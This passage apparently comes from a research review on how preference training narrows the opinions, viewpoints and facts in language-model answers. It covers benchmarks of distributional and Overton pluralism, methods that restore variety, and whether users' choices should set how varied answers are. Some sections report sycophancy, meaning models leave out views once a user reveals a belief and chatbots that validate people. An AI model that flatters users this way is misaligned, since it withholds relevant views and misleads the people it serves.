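Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each option, then compared these probabilities with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it. Their score for a single question is

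alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0. The table gives average scores for a base model and a later model that OpenAI tuned with human feedback.

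| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched all these groups less well than the base model, but the drop was about twice as large for very conservative people as for very liberal ones. Part of the drop probably came from the tuned model's certainty. On most questions it gave one option a probability above 99 percent, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was also above 99 percent. Liberals disagree with one another, so a model that always gives their most common answer still matches them poorly. The training objective predicts this kind of loss of distributional pluralism when β is low.

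The study is weaker evidence about where the political shift came from. OpenAI published few details about these models, so davinci may not be the exact starting point of text-davinci-003. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models, which suggests that tuning does not always cause such a shift. All nine models, including the base models, represented people over 65 poorly. The near absence of people that age among InstructGPT's contractors cannot explain this weakness in models that never learned from contractors.

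Santurkar and colleagues also tested steerable pluralism by telling models to answer as a member of a particular group. Most models then matched the group somewhat better, but they still matched some groups better than others.

### One side or both

A model that picks one option from a list might still present both sides in a conversation. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) therefore compared written answers from a small base model, Llama 2 7B, with those from its tuned version, Llama 2 Chat. The study collected five answers from each model to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on disputed topics and used GPT-4 to label each answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

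Most of the base model's answers took one side, and its five answers to a question often disagreed. Most of Llama 2 Chat's answers gave both sides, and they varied much less between attempts. Tuning reduced distributional pluralism and increased Overton pluralism. A person who asked once would usually have seen more views from the tuned model.

Length probably helped, since Llama 2 Chat's answers averaged 412 words, compared with 37 for the base model. Giving both sides isn't always an improvement, for example on the question that asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark.

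Lake and colleagues also checked whether tuning had removed useful information. For a smaller set of open-ended questions, GPT-4 judged how much of each base-model answer the tuned model's answer covered, and how helpful the base-model answer was. The base-model answers that were covered poorly tended to be unhelpful, so the researchers concluded that little useful information had been lost. But GPT-4 also went through preference training, so it may underrate the unusual material that such training tends to remove.

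### How many viewpoints an answer covers

Presenting "both sides" is a low standard when a question has more than two positions. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 Americans whether models' answers represented their own views. The study used 60 questions, 15 on political issues and 45 on broader subjects such as religion, work and family. For each of three questions, participants wrote down their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how fully each of eight models' answers represented their perspective.

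An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. An answer counted as covering a group's viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4 ("mostly represented"). The OvertonScore is the share of viewpoints that a model's answer covers, averaged over the questions.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.43, so a typical answer covered less than half of the viewpoints. Together, the eight answers covered 69 percent. Some of that gain may come from chance, because a group had eight opportunities to give a rating of 4.

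The basic score gives every viewpoint equal weight, however few people hold it. On gun control, o4-mini's answer covered the viewpoints of two of the six groups, so it scored 0.33. A second version of the score weights each group by its size. Under that version the answer scored 0.66, because the two groups contained 66 percent of the participants. The other seven models covered none of the six groups.

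Weighting all groups equally can make coverage look worse than most people would find it. On gay conversion therapy, the algorithm found 13 groups, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer covered two of them. Those two groups contained 82 percent of the participants, so the answer scored 0.82 when groups were weighted by size but 0.15 when they were weighted equally. The published figures imply that each of the other 11 groups consisted of a single person.

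But small groups don't fully explain the low scores, because many answers failed to satisfy even the largest group. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.52, and only one model, DeepSeek V3, scored higher, at 0.53. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may disagree about whether an answer represents their view, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

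### Why more viewpoints raise the score

In the formula, adding a viewpoint can raise the score but never lower it, even if nobody holds that view. Training a model on coverage alone would therefore encourage it to make long lists.

Like Yang and colleagues, Wu and Bodhwani recommend a second score alongside coverage. Their second score is validity, the share of the views in an answer that people support or regard as defensible. If an answer to the income question listed all four policies and four more that nobody supports, its validity would be 50 percent.

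Coverage also differs from political neutrality. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini had the highest OvertonScore, although users in an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall judged it the second most politically slanted model. A vague answer can avoid seeming slanted but leave no group feeling represented. Across the seven models in both studies, higher coverage went with greater perceived slant (a correlation of magnitude 0.41), but seven models are too few to establish a trade-off.

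Newer models do not clearly score better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would have rated three later models on the political questions. The predicted scores were 0.35 for Grok 4, 0.33 for GPT-5.1 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The older models scored 0.22 to 0.36 based on people's actual ratings. The predictions are approximate, since the same method overestimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 0.10.

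Coverage may be lower still in real conversations, where users often give their own opinion. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* broke people's written responses into separate claims and checked how many a model's answer included. Models covered fewer of them when the user had revealed a belief. Sycophancy can therefore reduce the number of views in an answer as well as change which view the answer endorses.

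A model may also be able to argue for a view that it leaves out by default. *POW* (short for "Political Overton Windows", 2025) tested which political positions models would defend. Most were unwilling or unable to argue for authoritarian positions or for socially liberal, economically right-wing ones. The range of positions that Llama models would defend widened from Llama 2 to Llama 4, to up to half of the political space tested. But in the OvertonScore study, Llama 4 Maverick's default answers scored slightly lower than Llama 3.3's on both political and other questions. Llama's greater willingness to argue for views on request, a form of steerable pluralism, did not come with greater Overton pluralism.

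In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, explicitly asking a small Qwen model for several perspectives raised its average coverage score from 16.6 to 27.2 out of 100. The default score was therefore low partly because the model left out perspectives it could produce.

### The same topics from fewer perspectives

An answer can mention the subjects people care about without reflecting how different people weigh them. Majer and colleagues studied this in reviews of 100 books, written by users of the website Goodreads and by five models. They grouped sentences that made similar points, such as complaints about the plot or praise for a character, and described each review by its mix of these points. They then sorted the human reviews of each book into five broad perspectives.

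With an ordinary prompt, each model's reviews of a book together covered 41 to 73 percent of the points that people made about it, but only 28 to 43 percent of the perspectives, or one or two of the five on average. A separate set of human reviews covered 98 percent of the perspectives.

A "perspective" here is a combination of points, not a stance for or against the book. The study sorted each book's reviews into five perspectives, and a different number might have changed the percentages. But the model's star ratings also varied less than those of human reviewers. On a subset of ten books, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 4.07 stars with a standard deviation of 0.57, while human reviewers averaged 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.30. Someone who read many of the model's reviews would have learned much of what readers discuss about a book but too little about how much they disagree.

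### The range of factual claims

The factual claims in AI assistants' answers have become more varied. Wright and colleagues tested 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including general ones such as democracy, as well as public figures and historical events from 12 countries. They asked each system about every topic in 200 ways, such as requesting an essay, and extracted 70 million claims from the answers. The effective number of claims rose over time in every model family except Qwen. The largest gains from one generation to the next came with GPT-5 and Gemma 3.

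This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' finding that newer models repeat themselves more, but that study gave models the same prompt repeatedly, while Wright and colleagues varied the prompt. A newer model might write nearly the same essay on democracy each time and still bring in different facts when asked for a speech or a summary.

All the systems were less varied than web search. The effective number of claims was 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied system, and 3,110 for up to 40 web pages from a Google search on the topic. Search was therefore 18.7 percent more varied than GPT-5. The researchers consider this figure a minimum because they had too few web pages to measure the full variety of search results. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026), a news report on the study, reverses the comparison by describing GPT-5 as trailing search by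 nearly 19 percent, when it was about 16 percent less varied.

The comparison describes what many people would see collectively, because few individuals read 40 web pages or ask an assistant the same thing in 200 ways. It counts false claims as well as true ones, so errors could account for part of the web's advantage.

### ChatGPT and Google

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, sampled 234,839 real conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025 and estimated that a search engine could have answered 21 percent of the users' messages. For a sample of those messages, they compared ChatGPT's answers with Google's top results. They measured the distance in embedding space between the average answer and the one farthest from it.

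The distance was 1.052 for Google's top five results and 1.027 for ChatGPT. Google was more varied on most topics, but ChatGPT was more varied on creative ones (1.190 against 1.114). The overall difference is small and may partly reflect style, because web pages have many authors while ChatGPT writes fairly consistently. The measure also pools answers to different questions, so it does not measure how many views a person would find on any one question. Wright and colleagues' count of claims is better evidence that search offers more varied information.

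Yu and colleagues also found that more diverse answers predicted slightly more diverse follow-up questions. They measured the diversity of a single answer or question by how far it was from the average one. When an answer's diversity was one standard deviation higher, the user's next question was 0.50 percent more diverse, after adjusting for the diversity of the user's previous question. The result is about unusual answers, so it does not show that people explore more after reading several viewpoints. The study was also observational, and an unusual subject could have produced both the unusual answer and the unusual question.

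### Preference training and other causes

Of the studies in this section, only those by Santurkar and colleagues and by Lake and colleagues compare base models with tuned ones. Neither separates the effects of preference training from those of training to imitate sample answers, which can also narrow a model's output. Lake and colleagues found that the base model answered more consistently when its prompt simply included a few sample answers, so some of the change seen after tuning may come from adopting the role of an assistant.

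The other studies tested finished assistants, so these studies alone don't show that preference training caused the assistants' low coverage, the shared lean of 21 models towards secular and self-expression values, or the lower approval that conservatives gave most default political answers.

The clearest evidence for another cause is for retrieval, in which a system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Wright and colleagues ran the same models with and without retrieval and found that it raised the effective number of claims by about 657, from an average of 940. The increase was largest for topics from countries with more varied search results (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text came to dominate the web.

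Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. The effective number was about 219 higher for small models than for medium-sized ones, and about 186 lower for large models than for medium-sized ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so favour the same familiar claims. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, some narrowing would occur even without preference training.

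Pre-training data may also affect whose knowledge appears. For topics from five of eight countries, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than local-language Wikipedia, and the reverse was true for none of the eight. The English prompts probably contributed. The large amount of English text that models learn from is likely another reason, but the study included no base models that could confirm this.

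Missing data is a less likely explanation for the book reviews. Majer and colleagues estimated that a large collection of web text used to train the OLMo models contained about 150,000 Goodreads reviews, and 77 of the 100 books appeared in the collection. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 to write from the viewpoints of many different people, its coverage of the points in human reviews rose from 72 to 98 percent, so it could make most of these points but often did not by default. Its coverage of perspectives rose only from 29 to 34 percent. Researchers could test whether later training caused that narrowness by using OLMo, whose developers also release the base models.

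## Methods that recover variety, and what they cost in approval

Assistants can often produce ideas and viewpoints that they leave out of their ordinary answers. Researchers have tried to recover this material by changing the training objective, the training data, the wording of the request, the contents of each answer, or when preferences enter the process. They have mostly measured quality with a reward model or a model judge, so there is little direct evidence about human approval.

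### Why a higher temperature is not enough

The simplest way to recover variety is to raise the temperature or loosen the cutoff that limits the model to its most probable tokens. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (*Sampling More, Getting Less*, 2026) studied 14 models and found that these changes cannot restore much variety without also producing bad text.

In one test, researchers stopped Qwen3.5-35B partway through a story and tried alternative next tokens, some ranked as low as 80,000th by the model. The model then completed each version, and a judge model decided whether the result was acceptable. Usable tokens turned up far down the ranking, mixed with unusable ones, so a cutoff strict enough to exclude the unusable tokens also discards good continuations. Raising the temperature causes a similar problem, because it moves probability from the few most likely tokens to a long tail that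 contains many unusable ones. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking usable tokens first.

The losses from a cutoff multiply as an answer gets longer. If a cutoff kept 90 percent of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, the model could still produce only about 12 percent of the good answers.

In one example from Slocum and colleagues, their DPO-trained model, sampled at a high temperature of 1.4, began a story about a doctor holding a sibling's hand in an airport, then lapsed into stray names and fragments of computer code. The trade-off between variety and quality is hard to avoid if a developer changes only how the model draws its tokens. Changing the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens makes it easier to add variety while preserving quality.

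### Separating the two jobs of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues' method, soft preference learning, gives separate weights to the KL penalty's reward for variety and its reward for staying close to the starting model:

maximise E[r(y)] + α · H(π) + β · E[ln π₀(y)]

Here α is the weight on entropy, H(π), and is unrelated to the α that measures typicality bias. Setting α equal to β restores the standard objective.

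The best model follows from the formula for the standard objective. The first and last terms can be combined into one adjusted reward, r(y) + β ln π₀(y). What remains is to maximise that reward plus α times the entropy, which is the standard problem with a uniform starting model and a penalty weight of α. The solution is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

The weight α now determines how strongly training exaggerates differences in reward, and the ratio β/α determines how much of the starting model's bias survives. Developers can also train this way without a reward model, as in DPO, by replacing the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula with α ln(π(A)/π(B)) − β ln(π₀(A)/π₀(B)).

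In the survey on income inequality, if the starting model gives all four policies equal probability, each policy's probability becomes proportional to its share of support raised to the power 1/α. β is 0.1 throughout the table. The last column gives the model's win rate against an assistant that always recommends the minimum wage, assuming that raters' preferences match the survey and that each assistant wins half the time when both recommend the same policy.

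| α | Minimum wage | Job training | Basic income | Tax cuts | Effective number | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 99.996% | 0.004% | 0.0002% | 0.000004% | 1.0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.02% | 1.1 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 88.3% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.6 | 47% |
| 1 | 55% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 3.2 | 38% |

Separate weights help when the starting model strongly favors one policy. If a model starts by recommending job training 70 percent of the time and the other policies 10 percent each, it still recommends job training 64 percent of the time under the standard objective at β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best model recommends the minimum wage 53 percent of the time, job training 23 percent, basic income 14 percent and tax cuts 10 percent, which is close to the survey.

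Every other policy loses to the minimum wage in a direct comparison. However it is trained, an assistant that sometimes recommends one of those policies must therefore lose some approval when raters compare single answers. On this question, distributional pluralism lowers approval by 12 percentage points.

Variety among answers of nearly equal quality loses much less approval. At α = 0.2, the survey answers hardly change, but in the stories that Slocum and colleagues print for that setting, the doctors have different names and the patients are a mother and a sister. The model's stances on 60 political statements also vary more than with ordinary DPO.

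Soft preference learning works like a temperature applied to whole answers. It flattens the distribution DPO would have produced but keeps the answers in the same order of probability, so the raters' favourite remains the most likely. Applying a temperature token by token does not guarantee this order.

To compare soft preference learning with DPO, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality: win rate on a chatbot benchmark with GPT-4o-mini as judge, the score from a separate reward model, and closeness to the starting model. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature in all nine combinations, and a better trade-off than DPO with various cutoffs in six.

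Quality still fell as α rose, and the researchers found that values between β and 1 worked best. They suggest that noisy data is one reason, since HH-RLHF raters disagree roughly 37 percent of the time and a higher α corrects fewer of their mistakes.

The researchers used mathematics problems to compare DPO with a version of their method in which α was only 10 percent larger than β. On hard grade-school problems, the new model found a correct answer at least once in 128 attempts 58 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for DPO. On easy ones, a single attempt was correct 24 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for DPO. A program that can check many attempts benefits from the change, but a person who asks once is more likely to get a wrong answer.

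### Training on several good answers

Another approach keeps the standard objective but changes which answers are compared. Diverse preference optimisation, which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, selects training pairs by diversity as well as quality. Among the good answers to a prompt, it favours ones that are rare or to which the model assigns a low probability, so the model learns to give such answers more often.

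*Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to AI agents, which complete tasks through a series of actions. The tasks came from a grid world with written instructions, a puzzle game in which players can change the rules, and a simulated online shop. Compared with ordinary DPO, two adapted versions changed average task success and the variety of successful strategies by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are weak evidence of how the original method works for stories or opinions, where many more answers are acceptable.

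Ko and colleagues' own method, direct diversity optimisation, teaches the model that several actions can be right. It starts from a successful attempt, returns to a decision partway through, and has a stronger model try other actions from that point. Each alternative is run to the end to see whether it succeeds. When one action succeeds and another fails, the model is trained to favour the successful one, as in DPO. When both succeed, training aims for a particular balance between them rather than favouring one.

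The target gives each successful action a probability proportional to the square root of its starting probability. If the starting model takes one successful route 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, the target is 75 and 25 percent, because the square roots are in a ratio of 3 to 1. In the grid world, this intermediate target worked better than keeping the starting proportions or making every successful action equally likely.

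| Model | Task success | Distinct successful strategies per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation training | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| DPO | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| DPO, temperature 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Direct diversity optimisation | 0.76 | 0.40 |

DPO made the agents slightly more successful and less varied, while direct diversity optimisation increased both success and variety. The extra strategies also helped agents recover from mistakes. When the researchers replaced one action in a successful attempt in the grid world, agents trained with direct diversity optimisation recovered 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for DPO.

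Ordinary DPO was therefore a poor choice for these tasks. However, the researchers could check automatically whether a strategy had worked, and they did not measure whether anyone liked it. An essay on the minimum wage can't be checked this way, so a developer would need people to say when two answers were equally good. In these experiments, versions of DPO that allow for such ties had lower average success than ordinary DPO and about the same variety.

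### Preserving the base model's choice of ideas

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* presents a method meant to prevent the loss of variety. The method separates what an answer is about from how well the model writes it, and lets later training change only the quality of the writing.

During pre-training, one model labels each passage with short tags for features such as topic, location and the people mentioned, and the model being trained learns to write the tags before the passage. During imitation training, the model sees a prompt, the tags for a sample answer, and the answer itself. It is trained to write the answer from the tags but not to predict the tags, so it still chooses tags much as it did after pre-training. When a user later asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags and then a story to match. One published example has the tag "LOCATION:Baghdad" and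 begins in a quiet corner of the world, with a young woman named Amira.

The researchers tested models with up to 2.5 billion parameters on their "Once upon a time" stories and measured the entropy of the features a judge model labelled. At the largest size, entropy was 8.56 for an ordinary base model, 6.88 after ordinary imitation training and 8.30 with the new method, which closed about 85 percent of the gap. Average accuracy on knowledge and reasoning tests was almost unchanged, at 62.3 percent against 62.4. In a model judge's ratings, the new method also gave more variety at the same story quality.

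The gain depended on using tags both in pre-training and when writing. When the 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote stories without first producing tags, entropy fell to 7.01. Adding tags only after pre-training gave little benefit, so a developer cannot easily apply the method to an existing model.

In a separate experiment, the researchers limited the sample stories to fewer topics. The range of topics in the model's own stories shrank accordingly after ordinary imitation training, but much less with the new method.

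The study applied the method to imitation training, not preference training. If raters consistently preferred stories about a girl in a cottage to stories set in Baghdad, preference training could still teach the model to write about the girl. The study did not collect human ratings, so we don't know whether readers would like the more varied stories as much.

### Asking for several answers at once

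Users cannot retrain a model, but they can change what they ask for. In verbalized sampling, the remedy that Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose for typicality bias, the prompt asks for several answers together with a probability for each. For a joke about coffee, the procedure is:

1. The user asks for five jokes, each with the probability that the model would give it.
2. The prompt tells the model to draw from its full range of answers, or only from unlikely ones, such as those with a probability below 0.10.
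3. The model writes all five jokes and their probabilities in a single reply.
4. The user picks a joke, or a program draws one. To get more, the user repeats the request.

The researchers argue that a model trained towards typical answers gives the most typical response to any request. If asked for one joke, it tells the best-known one, but if asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it gives a typical set, which can contain many different jokes. Asking for a set uses an ability that Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o, which could describe a distribution much more accurately than it could sample from one.

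A test with American states supports the idea. When asked directly to name states, models repeatedly named a few, such as California and Texas. The researchers also asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with a probability for each, and averaged ten replies. The average was close to how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text (KL divergence 0.12). Matching training text is different from distributional pluralism, because a state or an opinion can be common on the web without being common in the population.

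In creative writing, answers from verbalized sampling were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct prompting, and the method recovered 66.8 percent of the base model's diversity. Human evaluation scores rose by 25.7 percent, though this does not show that users would choose the varied answers over ordinary ones. The researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and more capable models benefited more. Users can get more unusual answers by asking for a lower probability threshold.

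The probabilities in verbalized sampling may not be necessary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, compared the method with asking a model to list every answer it could think of. They scored the results by diversity coverage, which is the sum of a reward model's ratings of each distinct answer, from 1 to 10, divided by the highest possible total for the number of answers requested. If a model gave the 50 answers requested, and 20 were distinct and rated 5 each, coverage would be 100 out of 500, or 20 percent.

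The table shows coverage after 200 answers to each of 92 open-ended questions, such as a request for a funny joke. As in the original version of verbalized sampling, the wording in the last two rows goes in the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's message.

| Request | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 26.1% | 24.8% |
| List all answers with probabilities | 23.8% | 19.6% |
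| System prompt: all answers | 24.6% | 16.9% |
| System prompt: all answers with probabilities | 25.5% | 17.5% |

For both models, the plain list did best. Asking for probabilities helped slightly in the system prompt and hurt in the user's message. This conflicts with Zhang, Yu and colleagues' finding that verbalized sampling produced more diverse creative writing than the alternatives they tried. The two studies measured diversity differently, and Liu and colleagues asked for as many answers as possible instead of five at a time. Their comparison also covers only two models, neither recent. Still, most of the benefit seems to come from having the model write its answers together, so it can avoid repeating itself. Negatively correlated sampling relies on the same effect to produce varied candidate answers for raters.

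Listing also lowers quality. In another test, Liu and colleagues used prompts from real chatbot users and averaged the results over 18 open models. When they asked for answers one at a time, 50 attempts gave 13.7 distinct answers with an average quality score of 4.9. Asking for lists gave 27.8 distinct answers, but the average score fell to 3.7. Answers near the end of a list were usually worse, so a short list should lower quality less. Zhang, Yu and colleagues kept their lists short because quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

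The drop from 4.9 to 3.7 is in scores assigned by a reward model, and some of it may reflect the length of the answers. On the 92 open-ended questions, listed answers were about a third as long as answers requested one at a time. Every weak item on a list also lowers the average, although someone who wants one good title for a memoir can ignore the other nineteen.

No model was best for every question, so the researchers improved variety and quality together by training a router, a small program that predicts which of the 18 models will give the best set of answers. The model with the highest coverage overall, the smallest version of OLMo 2, gave many distinct but mediocre answers. Compared with using that model for every question, the router raised coverage from 23.8 to 26.3 percent and the average quality score from 3.0 to 3.6. The number of distinct answers fell from 42.6 to 38.1 out of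 50, so the gain came from better answers, not more of them. The router also took two to three times as long.

### Rewarding an answer for the views it covers

A list of jokes gives the user sample diversity in one reply. For a disputed question, the user may want one coherent answer that explains the main positions. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains models to write such answers even when the user doesn't ask for several views.

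The training questions describe social situations, and each comes with at least five perspectives, most of them written by a language model and later reviewed by people. The assistant writes a list of perspectives, followed by a summary for the reader. It produces several such answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The score has three parts:

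- Coverage, worth up to 1.5 points, is the share of the reference perspectives that the answer includes. An embedding model matches each item on the assistant's list to at most one reference perspective, so the assistant can't earn credit twice for one idea.
- Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3 points, is the share of the listed perspectives that differ from one another.
- Format, worth up to 0.2 points, rewards the expected layout and penalises near-duplicate lines.

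This reward measures coverage, and no part of it predicts whether a reader would approve of the answer. It can also have the usual problems of coverage scores. The model's answers kept getting longer, because longer answers could match more perspectives, until the uniqueness part was added and their length stabilized. But when the researchers gave uniqueness the same weight as coverage, the coverage result for questions with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 43.7. The reward also doesn't penalize adding a distinct view that nobody holds, so it does not protect what Wu and Bodhwani call validity.

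On the researchers' own test questions, the small Qwen model scored 27.2 out of 100 before training, when explicitly asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without being asked. GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when explicitly asked. The small model improved less on an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, from 0.326 to 0.359, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Part of the improvement on the researchers' own questions may therefore come from learning what the reference lists tend to contain.

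GPT-5.4 also rated the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The small model's average score was 4.14 with an explicit request and 4.54 after training, so training did not lower the rated quality. The trained model's answers were also shorter, which should help with human readers. But people may mark down answers that include views they disagree with more than a model judge does. In the PARETO study, balanced answers with two positions lost little approval on average, but nobody knows how much an answer with five or ten perspectives would lose.

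### Selecting after generation

All the training methods above build a preference into the model, even if it is a preference for variety. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that developers should often train a model without preferences and apply preferences later, when someone uses its output.

The argument is easiest to see for a program that estimates whether an answer is acceptable. Suppose showing a bad answer does nine times as much harm as withholding a good one. The service should then show an answer only if its probability of being acceptable is at least

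9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

If the two errors later become equally serious, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.5 and keep using the same program. But if the developer had built the 9-to-1 ratio into training, and the program had learned to give nearly the same score to answers with a 60 percent chance of being acceptable and answers with a 95 percent chance, no later threshold could separate the two groups.

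Gans proves more generally that, under certain conditions, building preferences into training makes a model's predictions less informative, and that less informative predictions can't improve anyone's decisions, whatever they want to achieve. Some common ways of weighting errors violate these conditions and could make a model more informative.

Gans treats RLHF as a way of building preferences into a language model. It improves answers on average if the developer knows what users want and the reward measures it correctly. If users want different things, or their wishes change, it reduces the model's ability to serve them, a loss that Gans calls a "capability tax". RLHF can also amplify mistakes in the reward. The alternative is to keep the model broad, generate several answers and select among them, as in the best-of-16 method that Kirk and colleagues tested.

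Selecting later does not guarantee variety, however. Suppose a broad model recommends each of the four inequality policies a quarter of the time and writes 16 answers, from which a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. There is a 99 percent chance that at least one answer recommends the minimum wage. If the reward model scores that policy highest, users will almost always see it, much as they would after training with a low β. But the other policies are still available, so a service could pick at random among answers above a quality threshold, show several, or select with a personalised reward model, without retraining the assistant. The main drawback is the extra computing power, since the model writes 16 answers for every one it shows.

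Choosing also takes effort, and Gans accepts that this can reverse the conclusion. In a study that Gans cites, radiologists received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system but often overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. People may do better with a simpler tool that has already made some of the choice for them. When people would use either tool, the simpler one is better if the price of attention exceeds

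λ* = Δ_I / Δ_MI

Here Δ_I is the decision value lost by simplifying, and Δ_MI is the amount of information users no longer have to process. The threshold is low when the discarded information had little use, and it is easier to exceed for people who are busy or find probabilities hard. Gans adds that a developer can often avoid the dilemma by training a broad model and giving it a simple interface. For instance, an assistant could show one recommended answer and let users click to see other views.

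### When variety has to cost approval

If an assistant narrows to one of several equally good answers, better training can correct the problem. But when most people prefer one answer, adding variety must lower approval somewhat, as long as people are comparing individual answers.

Changing what people compare can sometimes avoid this loss. An assistant that offers all four policies in the income survey lets all users find their first choice, but they have to read more and see policies they may reject. Researchers could test this directly by asking users to choose between an ordinary answer and each method's output on their own questions.

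| Method | Kind of variety gained | Cost in approval | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature or looser cutoff | Sample diversity, including unusable text | Judged quality falls quickly at high settings | Developer, or user if the setting is available |
| Soft preference learning | Sample diversity; distributional pluralism as α approaches 1 | Small for near-equal answers; 12 points in the survey example at α = 1 | Developer |
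| Diverse preference optimisation | Sample diversity; little gain in adapted agent tasks | Almost no change in task success; approval not measured in those tasks | Developer |
| Direct diversity optimisation | Distinct successful strategies | Task success rose; approval not measured | Developer |
| Annotations | Sample diversity in subjects, settings and characters | Test accuracy almost unchanged; no human ratings | Developer, starting with pre-training |
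| Verbalized sampling or a plain list | Several different answers in one reply | For plain lists, average reward-model score fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10 | User |
| Overton reinforcement learning | Overton pluralism | Model judge's scores rose; readers' approval unknown | Developer |
| Selection after generation | Keeps different answers available; what users see depends on the selection rule | Depends on the selection rule; choosing takes effort | Developer keeps the model broad; service or user selects |

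## Whether user preference should decide how varied answers are

Developers can make an assistant's answers more varied, but sometimes at a cost in approval, so somebody has to decide how much variety is worth having. One view is that users should decide, through the answers they choose. The argument runs like this:

1. People's choices between answers show what serves them.
2. An assistant should serve its user.
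3. An assistant's answers should therefore be as varied as users' choices make them.

If user preference should decide how varied answers are, and people prefer a single recommendation on income inequality to a survey of four policies, then developers should train the assistant to recommend one policy. Critics of this view mostly accept that an assistant should serve its user, but they doubt that people's choices show what serves them, or that serving each user separately is good for users as a group.

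### The case for letting users decide

Users know things that a developer doesn't, such as why they are asking and how much they have already read. Someone who has spent a week studying the minimum wage may want help writing a letter in favour of it and have no use for another summary of the case against. Letting users decide also respects their autonomy, just as adults have the right to choose their own newspapers even if they choose badly.

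Overriding users' preferences also gives power to the developer. To build an assistant with Overton pluralism, a developer must decide which views are reasonable and how much support a view needs to be included. A company that did this for millions of people would be choosing much of what they read about politics.

Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, doubts that companies or governments are well placed to set the balance between agreeable and varied answers. Companies have a commercial reason to keep assistants agreeable. A government that required several perspectives would infringe freedom of speech, and it would have to audit conversations in which people reveal very private things to check compliance. It would also struggle to assign responsibility, because a user and an assistant often write a text together.

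Joshi concludes that users must decide how much agreeableness to give up, using adjustable settings that companies provide, with policymakers setting some minimum standards. This defers to users in a different way from the argument above, because people who change a setting have thought about variety, which they may not have done when picking the nicer of two answers.

### What a choice reveals

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the most thorough criticism of treating choices as the goal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They separate people's preferences about their own welfare from their all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. Both can differ from elicited preferences, which are whatever a training method collects. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say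 yes. Their answers may be a good guide to their immediate welfare, but they don't settle whether the model should reproduce the stories, because the question left out the writers' legal and moral claims. Similarly, a rater might enjoy an answer that supports a higher minimum wage and still think that voters ought to hear both sides.

Experiments on sycophancy found gaps of this kind. People liked a validating chatbot more than a challenging one but felt they had learned less from it. Using a sycophantic assistant for three weeks slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their other social interactions.

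The experiments show that a choice between answers captures one of several things a user cares about, and a developer who trains on those choices gives that one thing priority. They do not prove that the users chose wrongly. Some may have wanted comfort at the time and got it, and a user's feeling of having learned something is also only a self-report.

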